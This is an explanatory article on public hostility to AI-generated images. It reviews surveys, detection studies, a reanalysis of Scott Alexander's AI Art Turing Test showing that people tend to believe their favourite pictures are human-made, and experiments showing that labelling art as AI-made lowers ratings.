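# Public hostility to AI-generated images: why people object to pictures they cannot tell from human work

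## What the objections are and why they are puzzling

An AI-generated image is a picture made by a computer model trained on many existing images, usually from a written description. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with one company's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). These images now appear in advertisements, news articles, charity appeals and social media feeds.

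A large part of the public dislikes AI-generated images. In surveys, about half of American adults have a negative view of businesses that use AI to make advertisements, and about half say they would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it. Yet people often cannot tell AI-generated images from human work, and they often prefer the AI-generated ones when the images are unlabelled. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) found that even among the respondents most negative about AI art in one large online test, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite.

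### How a generator makes a picture

van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe the workings of DALL·E 2, a generator that OpenAI released in 2022. Newer systems differ in their internals, but the main ideas carry over to many of them. Training begins with pictures and their captions. One part of the system, called CLIP, turns both words and pictures into lists of numbers, and engineers adjust it until a picture and its own caption come out with similar lists. The other main part, a diffusion model, repairs damage. Engineers take a training picture and add random speckle a little at a time until nothing else remains, then adjust the model until it can run the process backwards.

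To use the finished generator, someone types a description, called a prompt. The program starts from a fresh field of speckle and removes it in small steps, using numbers derived from the prompt to steer each one towards a picture that fits the words. A different starting field gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce as many variants as the user wants. For their own experiment, van Hees and colleagues only had to type prompts such as "Paul Cezanne style still life painting" and keep the results that could pass for the painter's style. The program could imitate Cézanne only because its training pictures included many works by famous painters like him.

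People could often recognise early AI-generated images by hands with six or fused fingers and by misspelt gibberish on shop signs and banners. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recalls that badly drawn hands helped to expose the fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest in 2023, but warns that by 2025 the major models had improved so much that hands were no longer a reliable test. Lettering has improved too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text among the things its April 2026 model can render. In *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, Vargas (2026) tried current generators from Meta, Google and OpenAI and found that obvious failures were becoming less common and subtler ones had taken their place.

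Viewers still check the places where earlier AI images went wrong. Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, asked people which details they examined when deciding whether a painting was AI-made, and faces and hands commonly came first. Hands still give away some AI pictures, including some of the portraits in that study. But viewers never learn about the AI pictures they miss, so those who catch the bad ones can easily conclude that AI pictures are always easy to spot.

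### Detection, liking and judgment

People arguing about AI pictures tend to mix up three things that researchers measure separately: whether viewers can tell the pictures from human work, whether they like them, and what they think of them once they know AI made them.

Detection accuracy is the share of pictures that a person correctly identifies as human-made or AI-made. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50%. Some studies find accuracy only slightly above that. Huang and colleagues showed 356 participants six pairs of paintings, each with one human and one AI-made work, and participants picked the AI one 54.9% of the time. In two of the pairs, most participants mistook the human painting for the AI one, 67.4% of them in the worse case. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people told photographs from AI images with 54% accuracy, though Pavão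 had deliberately chosen difficult cases. A literature summary in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) likewise reports that human accuracy is often near chance as image quality rises.

People did better in other experiments. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, though accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. The best result comes from face portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time, with accuracy falling from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. Their task was easier than telling images apart in ordinary life, because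 they saw clean portraits one at a time, after four practice pictures with the answers supplied. Nobody tells people scrolling through a feed how many of the pictures are AI-made. The generators in the study also dated from July 2025. So "people cannot tell" is too strong as a general statement, because whether they can depends on the picture and on who is looking.

Asking people whether they can spot AI images is a poor substitute for testing them, partly because their answers depend so much on which question they are asked. *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), published by the media-monitoring company Meltwater with the pollster YouGov, reports that 62% of Americans agreed with the statement "I think I can spot AI-generated content". About a month later, YouGov asked American citizens how often they could tell a photo of a real person from an AI image, and only 31% answered always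 or usually (*AI Usage poll results*, 2026).

van Hees and colleagues showed 127 students pairs of pictures, one by a famous painter and one from DALL·E 2 in a similar style, and asked which they liked more, without mentioning AI. The students chose the AI picture more often than chance. A different group of 137, asked which picture in each pair a computer had made, did slightly better than chance. Oddly, the AI pictures the first group liked best were also the ones the second group found easier to identify, so the features that revealed a picture as AI-made did not seem to put people off.

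This study and others like it cannot show that AI pictures are better in general. The experimenters selected the AI pictures by hand and deliberately compared them with the painters' lesser-known works. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, express the same reservation about their own result. Their 201 participants gave AI pictures an average of 59.2 points for liking and human ones 47.3.

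Those 201 people also rated how likely they thought it was that AI had made each picture. On average they could not tell, and they rated the AI pictures as very slightly more human than the human ones. But the more strongly they suspected AI, the less they liked the picture, regardless of who or what had made it. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have suspected AI because they already disliked the picture. Only an experiment that varies what people are told about the same picture can separate these two explanations.

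The three measurements can diverge, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben each rate 20 pictures, ten by human artists and ten from a generator. They then guess the source of each picture, learn the correct answers, and rate the pictures again.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses out of 20 | 11 (55%) | 18 (90%) |
| Average rating of the AI pictures, no labels | 7 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |
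| Average rating of the same pictures, source known | 4 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |

Ana can hardly tell the pictures apart, likes the AI ones, and turns against them when she learns that AI made them. Her three-point drop is a label effect, which is a change in someone's rating of the same picture when they hear that AI made it rather than a person. Ben spots nearly all the AI pictures and thinks they are mediocre, but does not care where they came from. Neither is inconsistent. A person who cannot tell a stolen bicycle from an honestly sold one can still refuse to buy one they know is stolen. The blind test would contradict Ana only if she had claimed that AI pictures are ugly or that she can always recognize them.

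### What people object to

Some people do claim that the pictures are ugly, or at least all alike. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed a group of Chinese painters for several years. Around 2022, when the group's opinion of AI pictures was at its lowest, one of them said, "To me they all look the same—shallow, soulless". Blind ratings can contradict this objection more directly than any of the others.

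Another complaint is that nobody meant anything by the picture. For their opinion article *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman surveyed 150 Americans, and 81% saw a difference in emotional value between human and AI art. The survey is small and unpublished, but another of its results helps clarify the complaint. Asked whether people who make art with AI are artists, 42% said yes, provided that the person gives the AI significant guidance. These respondents wanted a person to direct the work but did not require it to be made by hand.

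People also object that AI pictures deceive. A photograph suggests that a scene took place, and an actor in an advertisement suggests that a real person stood in front of a camera. When YouGov asked 2,012 British adults about AI-generated actors in July 2026, one opponent called them a "manipulation", and 94% of respondents wanted companies to disclose them. This objection grows stronger as generators improve, because pictures that are harder to detect can mislead more completely.

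People also object to how the models were made. Developers trained them on artists' work, in many cases without asking or paying, and artists have since sued over it. The title of a small interview study of queer artists, *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), comes from one of the participants. In a survey of about 250 artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 81% wanted developers to disclose in detail which images they train on.

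Among the same artists, 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, but 46% called the models a positive development for art. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some artists held both views.

The last complaint is about quantity. A picture that would bother nobody on its own becomes tiresome when it is the thousandth of its kind, and this is much of what people mean by "slop". Gartner's *49% of U.S. Consumers Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse* (2026) may partly reflect this, although it surveyed only 307 people and asked about content of every sort. General hostility to AI adds to all these complaints. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* links that hostility to anxiety about the environment and the power of technology companies, neither of which has much to do with any particular picture.

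Meltwater and YouGov gave 9,869 adults in seven countries a list of possible concerns about generative AI in content creation. The most common concern was fake news and scams, at 73%, and 67% worried that it may be hard to tell whether a person or AI had made something. Copying people's work without credit concerned 58%, and lost creative jobs 57%. A lack of creativity or human perspective came last, at 43%. The question covered video and sound as well as images, and the list didn't include pictures looking bad or there being too many of them, so the results don't show how those two concerns would rank. Still, the concerns people picked most often apply even when a picture is beautiful.

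### How common the hostility is

Half of US consumers would prefer to do business with brands that do not use generative AI in messages, advertising and content for consumers, according to Gartner's *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI in Consumer-Facing Content* (2026). Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to marketing departments, ran the survey itself. The only fieldwork mentioned in its March 2026 announcement took place in October 2025, with 1,539 people. The question, as Gartner reports it, did not ask respondents to weigh this preference against any difference in price or quality.

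The Meltwater survey, which YouGov ran in late February and early March 2026, found a milder reaction. When asked how knowing that AI had generated a brand's content would affect their trust in the brand, 32% said they would trust it less and 15% said they would trust it more. Respondents could also say that it made no difference or that it depended on how the brand used AI. 52% were uncomfortable with generative AI creating images, and 38% were comfortable. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and the report ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of Meltwater's software.

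British responses vary with the wording of the question. In the Meltwater survey, 42% of Britons said they would trust a brand less, compared with 78% in YouGov's July poll four months later. Opinion may have changed in those four months, but the YouGov question was about AI-generated actors, who stand in for people, while the Meltwater question was about content of any kind and gave respondents a way to say "it depends".

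The best general measure comes from a survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, for which Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 American adults in May. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports that 49% view businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively, 19% view it positively, and 32% are neutral. Yet 53% find it acceptable for a business to use AI for the final text, images or videos of an advertisement if it clearly discloses this, so some people who dislike the practice evidently still find it acceptable when disclosed. Even with disclosure, 62% reject AI-made people and voices.

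None of these questions concerns a picture that the respondent already likes. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* comes closer. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults to imagine really liking a painting and later learning that AI had made it. They split almost evenly, with 49% saying they would like it less and 48% saying their view would not change. These answers are predictions, and people may misjudge how they would react to a real painting.

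In the United States, younger adults tend to be more hostile than older ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the hostility came from older people's unease with new technology. Two thirds of adults under 30 told Pew they would like the painting less, against 36% of those aged 65 and over, and in the Gallup survey the youngest adults were also the most negative about AI in advertising. Britons aged 18 to 34 were likewise somewhat harsher on AI actors than those over 55. In Australia, YouGov found in May 2026 that 45% of people would trust a brand less for using AI-generated advertisements, but there older respondents were more sceptical than younger ones.

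## The AI Art Turing Test: what 11,123 people chose and believed

Survey answers show how people expect to react to AI-generated pictures, but in the autumn of 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander collected reactions to actual ones. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked readers to say which were which and then name their favourite. He called this the AI Art Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's.

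The AI Art Turing Test had 11,123 participants. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (Alexander, 2024) reported that the median participant got 60% right and that the two most popular pictures were both AI-made. Alexander also published the anonymised answers, which Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng reanalysed in October 2026 to find out what people had believed about the pictures they liked best.

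### How Alexander chose the pictures

Alexander first planned 40 pictures, with five human and five AI works in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. Readers who make AI art then sent him so many good submissions that he raised the total to 50. The human works ranged from an Italian panel of around 1435 to fan art for the game Warhammer, and included pieces by Gauguin, Klee and Basquiat.

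He removed the easy clues from both the AI and the human pictures. He rejected AI submissions with garbled text, misshapen hands or similar deformities, and mostly avoided the recognisable style of OpenAI's DALL-E generator. Among human works, he tried to avoid legible text, since generators of the time usually garbled it. He also avoided complicated poses such as wrestling, which generators drew with limbs emerging from nowhere, and pop art, whose clean lines and repeated images they handled badly. He acknowledged that this left a test of whether people can recognise AI art from subtle differences in style and quality. Someone looking at unselected pictures in 2024 would usually have had more clues.

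The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a quiz about AI. More than half of the people in Chen's main analysis said they occasionally read about art or visit museums, and about 4% called art their job or greatest passion. Alexander asked respondents what they thought of AI art purely as art, leaving aside questions such as plagiarism. A third were negative, about a quarter neutral, and the rest positive.

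### How well people told them apart

Respondents judged 63% of the human-made pictures and 42% of the AI-made pictures to be human work, so they could tell the two apart a little. The average score was 60.6%, close to the median score.

Style misled many respondents, who assumed that oil paintings were human and digital images were AI even though Alexander had warned them not to. He calculated that if each style had been half human and half AI, respondents would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century-style pictures human, but only 31% of the digital ones. Most believed that people had painted the AI-made Impressionist pictures. The test had only one real Impressionist painting, a village scene by Gauguin, and slightly more than half took it for AI. About Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* (1827), 60% of respondents made the same mistake, perhaps because the Greek lettering on its temple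 looks like garbled English. Only 16% recognized the digital artist Mitchell Stuart's picture of a giant ship as human work.

Some respondents did much better than average. Five got 49 of the 50 right, which is nearly impossible by luck even among 11,000 people. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who hated AI art averaged 68%. A friend of Alexander's, who makes digital art under the name Ilzo, picked out AI pictures that he had thought were well disguised. She described one of them, a ruined gateway, as "superficially detailed, but all the details are bad and incoherent". Its ornaments resemble nothing in particular, and its left and right columns have different designs for no reason. She said that a human artist who doesn't know what a detail should be leaves it vague.

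So some people who dislike AI pictures may be reacting to flaws that others miss. But training in art does not reliably help people tell AI pictures from human work. Huang and colleagues tested viewers on six pairs of paintings. The 57 with professional art training scored 52.6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, while those with only some training scored 58.4%. Six pairs is a small sample, though, and viewers did worst on the pair that included Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, whose smooth surfaces and stiff, symmetrical figures may have looked machine-made.

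The score also depends on how the experimenter sets the task. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tested 46 Polish students, who got 75% right when they saw an AI picture next to a human one and 46% when they saw one picture at a time. Comparison probably helped them. But the test used only three single pictures, which were different from the paired ones, and one of them fooled 78% of the students, so the choice of pictures could account for much of the gap.

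### What people believed about their favourites

The most popular picture in Alexander's test was *Riverside Cafe*, an Impressionist-style AI image by a reader named Jack Galler. Another of Galler's pictures, *Leafy Lane*, came second, and six of the top ten were AI-made. Alexander pointed out that most of the Impressionist pictures in the set were AI-made, so respondents may just have liked Impressionism. Without the Impressionist pictures, the top two are human works and four of the top ten are AI-made.

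Counting people's favourites shows a weaker preference for AI images than counting the pictures on a top-ten list. Of all the favourites that Chen and colleagues analysed, 55.6% were AI-made, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged, a difference of 3.4 percentage points.

Respondents were more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Of the 9,152 who named a favourite and had also judged whether a human or AI made it, 76.6% thought it was human-made. Among respondents who did not choose those same pictures, 54.6% thought so.

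Part of such a gap could come from the people or the pictures. Some people answer "human" more readily than others, and some pictures look more human to everybody. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression, a method that divides an outcome into separate contributions:

judged human = β × favourite + a term for the person + a term for the picture + error

In symbols:

JudgedHumanᵢⱼ = β × Favouriteᵢⱼ + αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

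Here *i* stands for a person and *j* for a picture. JudgedHuman is 1 if the person called the picture human, and Favourite is 1 if it was their favourite; both are otherwise 0. The term α measures how often the person says "human" in general, γ measures how human the picture looks to everyone, and ε is whatever remains. The number of interest is β, the extra chance that someone will call a picture human when it is their favourite.

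Suppose that 57% of people call a certain picture human, and that one respondent says "human" 5 percentage points less often than average. Under the model, this respondent has a 52% chance of calling the picture human, plus β if it is their favourite. Chen and colleagues estimate β at 22.1 points, which brings the chance to about 74%. The margin of error is under one point either way if one treats these 50 pictures as fixed, and about two and a half points if one allows that Alexander could have chosen others.

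The association was almost the same size for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4). It was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points.

This makes recognition an unlikely explanation. Someone who had seen a famous Basquiat before might both love it and know that a person made it, but nobody could correctly recognize an AI-made picture as a famous human work. Among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before, the association was 22.6 points, no smaller than in the full sample.

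A shared taste in styles explains little of the association either. People who love old paintings might call every old-looking painting human, including their favourite. To test this, Chen and colleagues grouped pictures that the same people tended to call human, then compared each favourite only with other pictures in its group. The association shrank a little, to 20.0 points with four groups and 19.0 with eight.

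These results are compatible with those of van Hees and colleagues, whose students most liked the AI pictures that other students found easiest to identify. Van Hees and colleagues compared pictures with one another, while the regression adjusts for each picture's average appearance and measures what its own fans believed. *Ancient Gate*, the gateway that Ilzo disliked, shows both patterns. It was one of the ten most popular pictures in Alexander's test. Most of its fans knew it was AI, but 22% thought a person had made it, compared with only 9% of non-fans.

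### Better judgement or a lower bar

People called their favourites human more often. If this was because they judged those pictures more carefully, they should have been better at recognising both human and AI work among them. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to give one of the answers.

| | People judging their favourite | Other people judging the same pictures |
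|---|---|---|
| Human-made pictures called human | 87% | 65% |
| AI-made pictures called human | 68% | 46% |
| Difference | 19 points | 19 points |

The fans recognised more of the human works, but they also mistook more of the AI works for human ones. Both percentages are 22 points higher among the fans, so the difference between them is the same.

The theory assumes that each picture gives a viewer some impression, strong or weak, that a human made it, and the viewer answers "human" when that impression passes a threshold. To find the threshold, researchers convert each percentage into a position on a bell curve, written *z*, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For favourites, 87% becomes 1.13 and 68% becomes 0.47. For other people, 65% becomes 0.39 and 46% becomes −0.10.

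The ability to tell the two kinds apart, called *d′*, is the first number minus the second. It is 0.66 for favourites and 0.49 for other people, a small improvement of 0.17. The threshold, called *c*, is the average of the two numbers with its sign reversed. It is −0.80 for favourites and −0.14 for other people, and a lower value means a viewer needs less convincing before saying "human". The threshold moved by 0.66, about four times as much as the ability did.

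Each respondent had only one favourite, so the calculation compares groups of people, not changes in any one person's threshold. It also cannot show whether people lowered their threshold for pictures they liked or whether liking a picture made it seem more human, whoever had made it. In either case, liking a picture is a poor way to find out who made it.

The association was about as strong among respondents who said they mainly searched for small errors, such as badly drawn hands (23.4 points), as among those who said they took good or creative art to be human (23.8 points). It was weakest, at 7.4 points, among the 63 people who called AI art their job or greatest passion, but that estimate is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

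### Do people who hate AI art secretly prefer it?

Alexander reported that 1,278 respondents gave AI art the lowest possible rating, yet their two most common favourites and half of their top ten were AI-made. Landymore reported this finding on the technology site Futurism, in *Even People Who Hate AI Art Appear to Actually Prefer AI Art*, and warned that the test was unscientific and the AI pictures were carefully selected.

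The top of the list is weak evidence for the claim, because a picture can come first among 50 with few votes. *Riverside Cafe* came first overall with about 7%. The share of people who hate AI art but chose any AI-made picture is more useful. Chen and colleagues report this share for each level of opinion, along with the share who mistook their AI-made favourite for human work.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Of those, believed it was human-made | AI-made favourite believed human, as share of the whole group |
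|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Among the most negative respondents, 47% × 80% is about 37%. Among the most positive, 60% × 56% is about 34%. The most negative respondents chose AI-made favourites less often but were fooled more often when they did, and the two differences nearly cancel.

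Of every 100 people at the hostile end of the scale, 53 chose a human work, 37 chose an AI work they thought was human, and about 10 knowingly chose an AI work. At the enthusiastic end, about 26 in 100 knowingly chose an AI work. AI made 52% of the pictures, so the hostile group picked AI works slightly less often than they would have by choosing at random. On these figures, they did not prefer AI art, even unknowingly.

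They are also not hypocrites for liking the AI pictures they chose. Someone can dislike AI art as a category and still love one example, particularly one that seems to be by a person. Alexander also said they may be tired of seeing so many bad AI pictures in the same style, which he had kept out of the test.

The result counts against a claim some haters might make, that they can always tell AI images from human work. They were the most accurate group overall, at 63.9%, but when their favourite picture was AI-made, they recognised it as such only 20% of the time.

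Chen and colleagues found two reasons why haters were fooled more often than enthusiasts. First, haters' AI-made favourites looked more human to other respondents too, 54% of whom thought those pictures were human, compared with 38% for enthusiasts' AI-made favourites. Second, when a hater and an enthusiast had the same AI-made favourite, the hater was still about 9 percentage points more likely to think a person had made it. Perhaps haters' dislike of AI made them unwilling to believe that a picture they loved came from a machine. The test may also have shaped their opinion of AI, since Alexander asked for it only after they had judged all the pictures.

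### Why liking and belief go together

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations. One is that people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it. In experiments that label pictures by source, people give lower ratings to those labelled as AI. The association was also strongest among the haters (24.8 points), who presumably care most about human authorship, and weakest among the enthusiasts (16.6). The order of the questions would have contributed too, because respondents named a favourite at the end and could have picked it from the pictures they had already decided were human.

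Conversely, a viewer who finds a picture moving may conclude that somebody with feelings must have made it. Chen and colleagues call this the beauty-is-human inference. Some respondents made it explicitly, citing a "gorgeous composition" or "artistic vision", and 80% of the explanations with such words accompanied the answer "human". But only 1.7% of all explanations contained such words, compared with 13.9% that mentioned technical clues such as hands and errors. People may reason from beauty without saying so, but these explanations cannot show how many do.

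A poetry experiment gives better evidence that people are more likely to think a work is human if they like it. Porter and Machery had 230 people rate ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT, and guess the source of each poem after rating it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of answering "human", for both AI and human poems. Readers' taste misled them here, because they gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18, and they identified the source correctly only 47.3% of the time. But a reader can suspect from the first line that a poem is by AI and rate it lower for that reason, so asking for the rating first does not guarantee that readers judged the poem's quality before its source.

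The third explanation is that something else in the viewer's response produces both answers. A picture that seems to have been made with some purpose might be more enjoyable and also look more human. The association is as strong for AI-made pictures, so it cannot depend on a quality that only human works have, but AI pictures can seem purposeful too. The regression removes only how purposeful a picture looks on average, so differences in how purposeful it looks to each viewer could still produce the association.

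Finally, people may just want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has called a picture human may feel more comfortable naming it as their favourite, and vice versa. An earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues randomised whether its 65 participants rated the pictures or judged their source first, and the order made no difference. That result is consistent with this explanation, but also with some of the others.

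All four may be at work, and the first two could reinforce each other. To separate those two, Chen and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment based on research on mood. People in a good mood report being more satisfied with their lives, but not if someone first points out where the mood came from. An experimenter might play pleasant music while people look at a picture, and remind half of them that the music could be affecting how they feel. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and answering "human", but it should make little difference if they like the picture because they already believe a human made it.

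### Objections to the test

Alexander chose pictures that would fool people, as critics of the test say and he acknowledged. Hobbyists sent in AI pictures they were proud of, and Alexander kept the best. The quality of *Riverside Cafe* is therefore partly due to Galler's and Alexander's judgment, as well as to the generator. Alexander also held the human pictures to a high standard, and they included works that had hung in museums or sold for millions. But neither the 60% score nor the popularity of the AI pictures can be generalized to all AI pictures.

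The selection of pictures is less of a problem for the link between liking and belief, which appears for every picture in the set, from those that fooled nearly everyone to those that fooled almost nobody. A different set would probably change the size of the link, but only a very different one could make it disappear.

Readers of Alexander's blog are probably more interested in AI than most people, and some may have seen others discussing the answers before they took the test. Chen and colleagues also could not check whether anyone took it twice. The share of respondents who dislike AI art is therefore a poor guide to public opinion. Comparisons between a respondent's favourite picture and their other answers are safer because both come from the same person, but nobody has yet repeated them with a representative sample.

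The writer Max Read objected to the quiz's whole format because it measures how people react to "a series of jpegs, stripped of all context", a criticism Frank Lantz endorses in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*. A painting has a size, a texture and a particular location, and a small image on a screen loses most of that. Lantz adds that a work's meaning also depends on the situation in which the artist made it and on the works that came before and after. For example, Alphonse Mucha's *Meeting at Křížky* (1916), which appeared in the test as *White Flag*, belongs to a series on the history of the Slavs and shows a gathering of the religious movement whose demands led to the Hussite Wars.

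Read also argued that most of the AI pictures were kitsch, and that it is no surprise if people like kitsch. Alexander had anticipated a similar argument, writing that people tend to admire what is prestigious and look down on what is new or easy, for reasons that have little to do with the picture. Lantz grants that Alexander has a point about snobbery, but notes that artists such as Duchamp and Warhol have been exploring it for a century. He thinks corniness is also a real problem, and more than a matter of status.

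Read's objection is strong if the question is whether AI can make art as good as Gauguin's, because a vote on small images cannot settle that. It is weaker against the test as a study of everyday viewing, because people scrolling through a feed mostly see pictures much as Alexander's readers did, on a screen and with no reliable information about who made them. The objection also helps explain why someone might think less of a picture after learning its source. If how a picture was made is part of what it means, then knowing this is relevant to judging it, and a blind test excludes that information by design.

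### Newer generators

Alexander's pictures date from 2024, and generators have improved a lot since. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested newer ones on the kinds of photographs people submit in refund or insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and cracked screens. They collected 200 real photographs, had an AI model describe each one, and had six generators each make one picture from every description. This gave them 1,200 AI images and much less room for hand-picking than Alexander had.

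The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, a little better than Alexander's readers, but their accuracy varied widely by generator. On images from the two strongest, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, they were right 48.5% and 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The choice of subject probably contributed. In Alexander's test, people who called a picture too perfect, too clean or too smooth usually judged it to be AI. Tan and colleagues chose real photographs with poor lighting and clumsy framing and prompted the generators to reproduce such flaws, so polish was less useful for telling them apart. Portraits have been easier to identify, but the generator matters there too. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o's portraits were harder to spot than those from Google's Imagen 3, and that people using phones did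 almost four points worse than people at computers.

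## Experiments that change only the label

Most people who took Alexander's test believed that a person had made their favourite picture. But they had formed that belief themselves, so nobody could tell whether it had raised their opinion of the picture. In a label experiment, researchers show everyone the same pictures but decide at random whether to tell each person that a picture was made by AI or by a human. Because the pictures are identical, any consistent difference in the ratings has to come from the labels.

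Researchers have found label effects for music, poetry and dance as well as pictures, and similar effects that have nothing to do with AI. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which people preferred wine they wrongly believed was expensive, and preferred original artworks to forgeries that looked identical. So there may be nothing unusual about marking down a picture because AI made it.

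### One experiment from start to finish

Bellaiche and colleagues took 30 AI-made paintings from the website Artbreeder. Half showed recognisable things and half were abstract. They recruited 150 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them they would evaluate art and fill in questionnaires about how they think.

Each participant saw all 30 paintings in random order, each labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". The computer assigned the labels at random for each participant, so the same painting could have different labels for different people, and each person saw about 15 paintings with each label. Participants rated every painting from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful it was, how profound or meaningful it was, and how much money it would be worth. They also had to repeat what the label said, and the researchers discarded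 the 113 of 4,470 cases in which participants got this wrong.

The human label raised all four ratings, but it affected profundity and worth, meaning what people thought a painting would sell for, much more than liking and beauty. The effect size, which is the difference between the average ratings divided by their spread, was 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth. In a second experiment with the same paintings and 148 other people, the human label added about a quarter of a point to liking and half a point to worth.

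Every picture in the experiment was AI-made, so the human label was always false. The results therefore could not come from a real difference in quality between human and AI work. But the researchers did not ask whether participants believed the labels, and anyone who recognised a "human" painting as AI-made would have reduced the measured effect.

In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) randomly labelled 28 images as human or AI work. Half were lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Andy Warhol, and half were AI imitations of the same styles. The 119 participants rated AI-labelled images lower on all eight qualities they judged, although more than 70% said they could not have told the images apart without the labels. For *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made 200 paintings with a recent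 Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, and kept 94 that people on a university campus could not reliably identify as AI work when each appeared next to a human painting. Then 65 participants rated 40 of these with random labels. The same paintings averaged 5.29 out of 7 when labelled as human work and 4.87 when labelled as AI work, so better generators have evidently not removed the bias against the AI label.

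### How large the effect is

Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, showed each of 470 American participants at most one picture, so nobody could compare labels. About a third saw no picture, and the rest saw one of three AI-made images. Some of the viewers read that a generative AI had made the image, and others read that it was by Mika J. Baker, a fictional artist said to have been born in 1956 and to have studied at Dartmouth College. The viewers then rated how beautiful and moving the image was on a seven-point scale.

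The average was 4.93 for the supposed Baker and 4.32 for AI. Dividing the difference of 0.61 by the typical spread of the ratings, about 1.31, gives an effect size of 0.47. A formula turns this into the chance that a random rating under one label is higher than a random rating under the other:

chance that the human-label rating is higher = Φ(d / √2)

Here *d* is the effect size, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For *d* = 0.47, that point is 0.33, and 63% of the curve lies below it. So if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed the work was Mika Baker's would have given the higher rating about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The formula assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of a seven-point scale.

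A 63% chance is enough to matter to someone selling pictures, but a person who saw the AI label still often liked the picture more than a person who saw the human one. Some of the difference may be due to Baker's biography, because a painter with a name, an age and a degree gives a viewer more to think about than an anonymous "human-created" label does.

### De Rooij's meta-analysis

The results of an experiment depend on its pictures, participants and questions. A meta-analysis averages many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, did this for experiments that compared responses to visual art people were told AI had made with responses to art labelled as human-made or not labelled. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the search covered January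 2017 to September 2024 and produced 191 effect sizes. De Rooij's published summary sorts 159 of them into three groups, following a theory that divides the experience of art into perception, feeling and meaning.

| What participants judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Negative, small |
| Emotion and value, such as liking, beauty and awe | 27 | 94 | Negative, small |
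| Meaning, such as intent, skill and profundity | 26 | 49 | Negative, moderate |

By convention, an effect of around 0.2 is small and one of around 0.5 is moderate. With a small effect, someone who saw the human label would give a higher rating than someone who saw the AI label about 56% of the time. With a moderate effect, that rises to about 64%. Bellaiche and colleagues' results follow the same pattern.

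The result for perception has attracted attention because it suggests that a label can change how colourful a picture looks. It is the weakest of the three results because it rests on only six studies. Participants who disapprove of a picture may also rate everything about it lower, including its colours. Horton and colleagues found lower ratings for colour and brightness when each participant saw both labels, but the difference was not significant when each participant saw only one. If the label changed what people saw, it should have done so in both cases.

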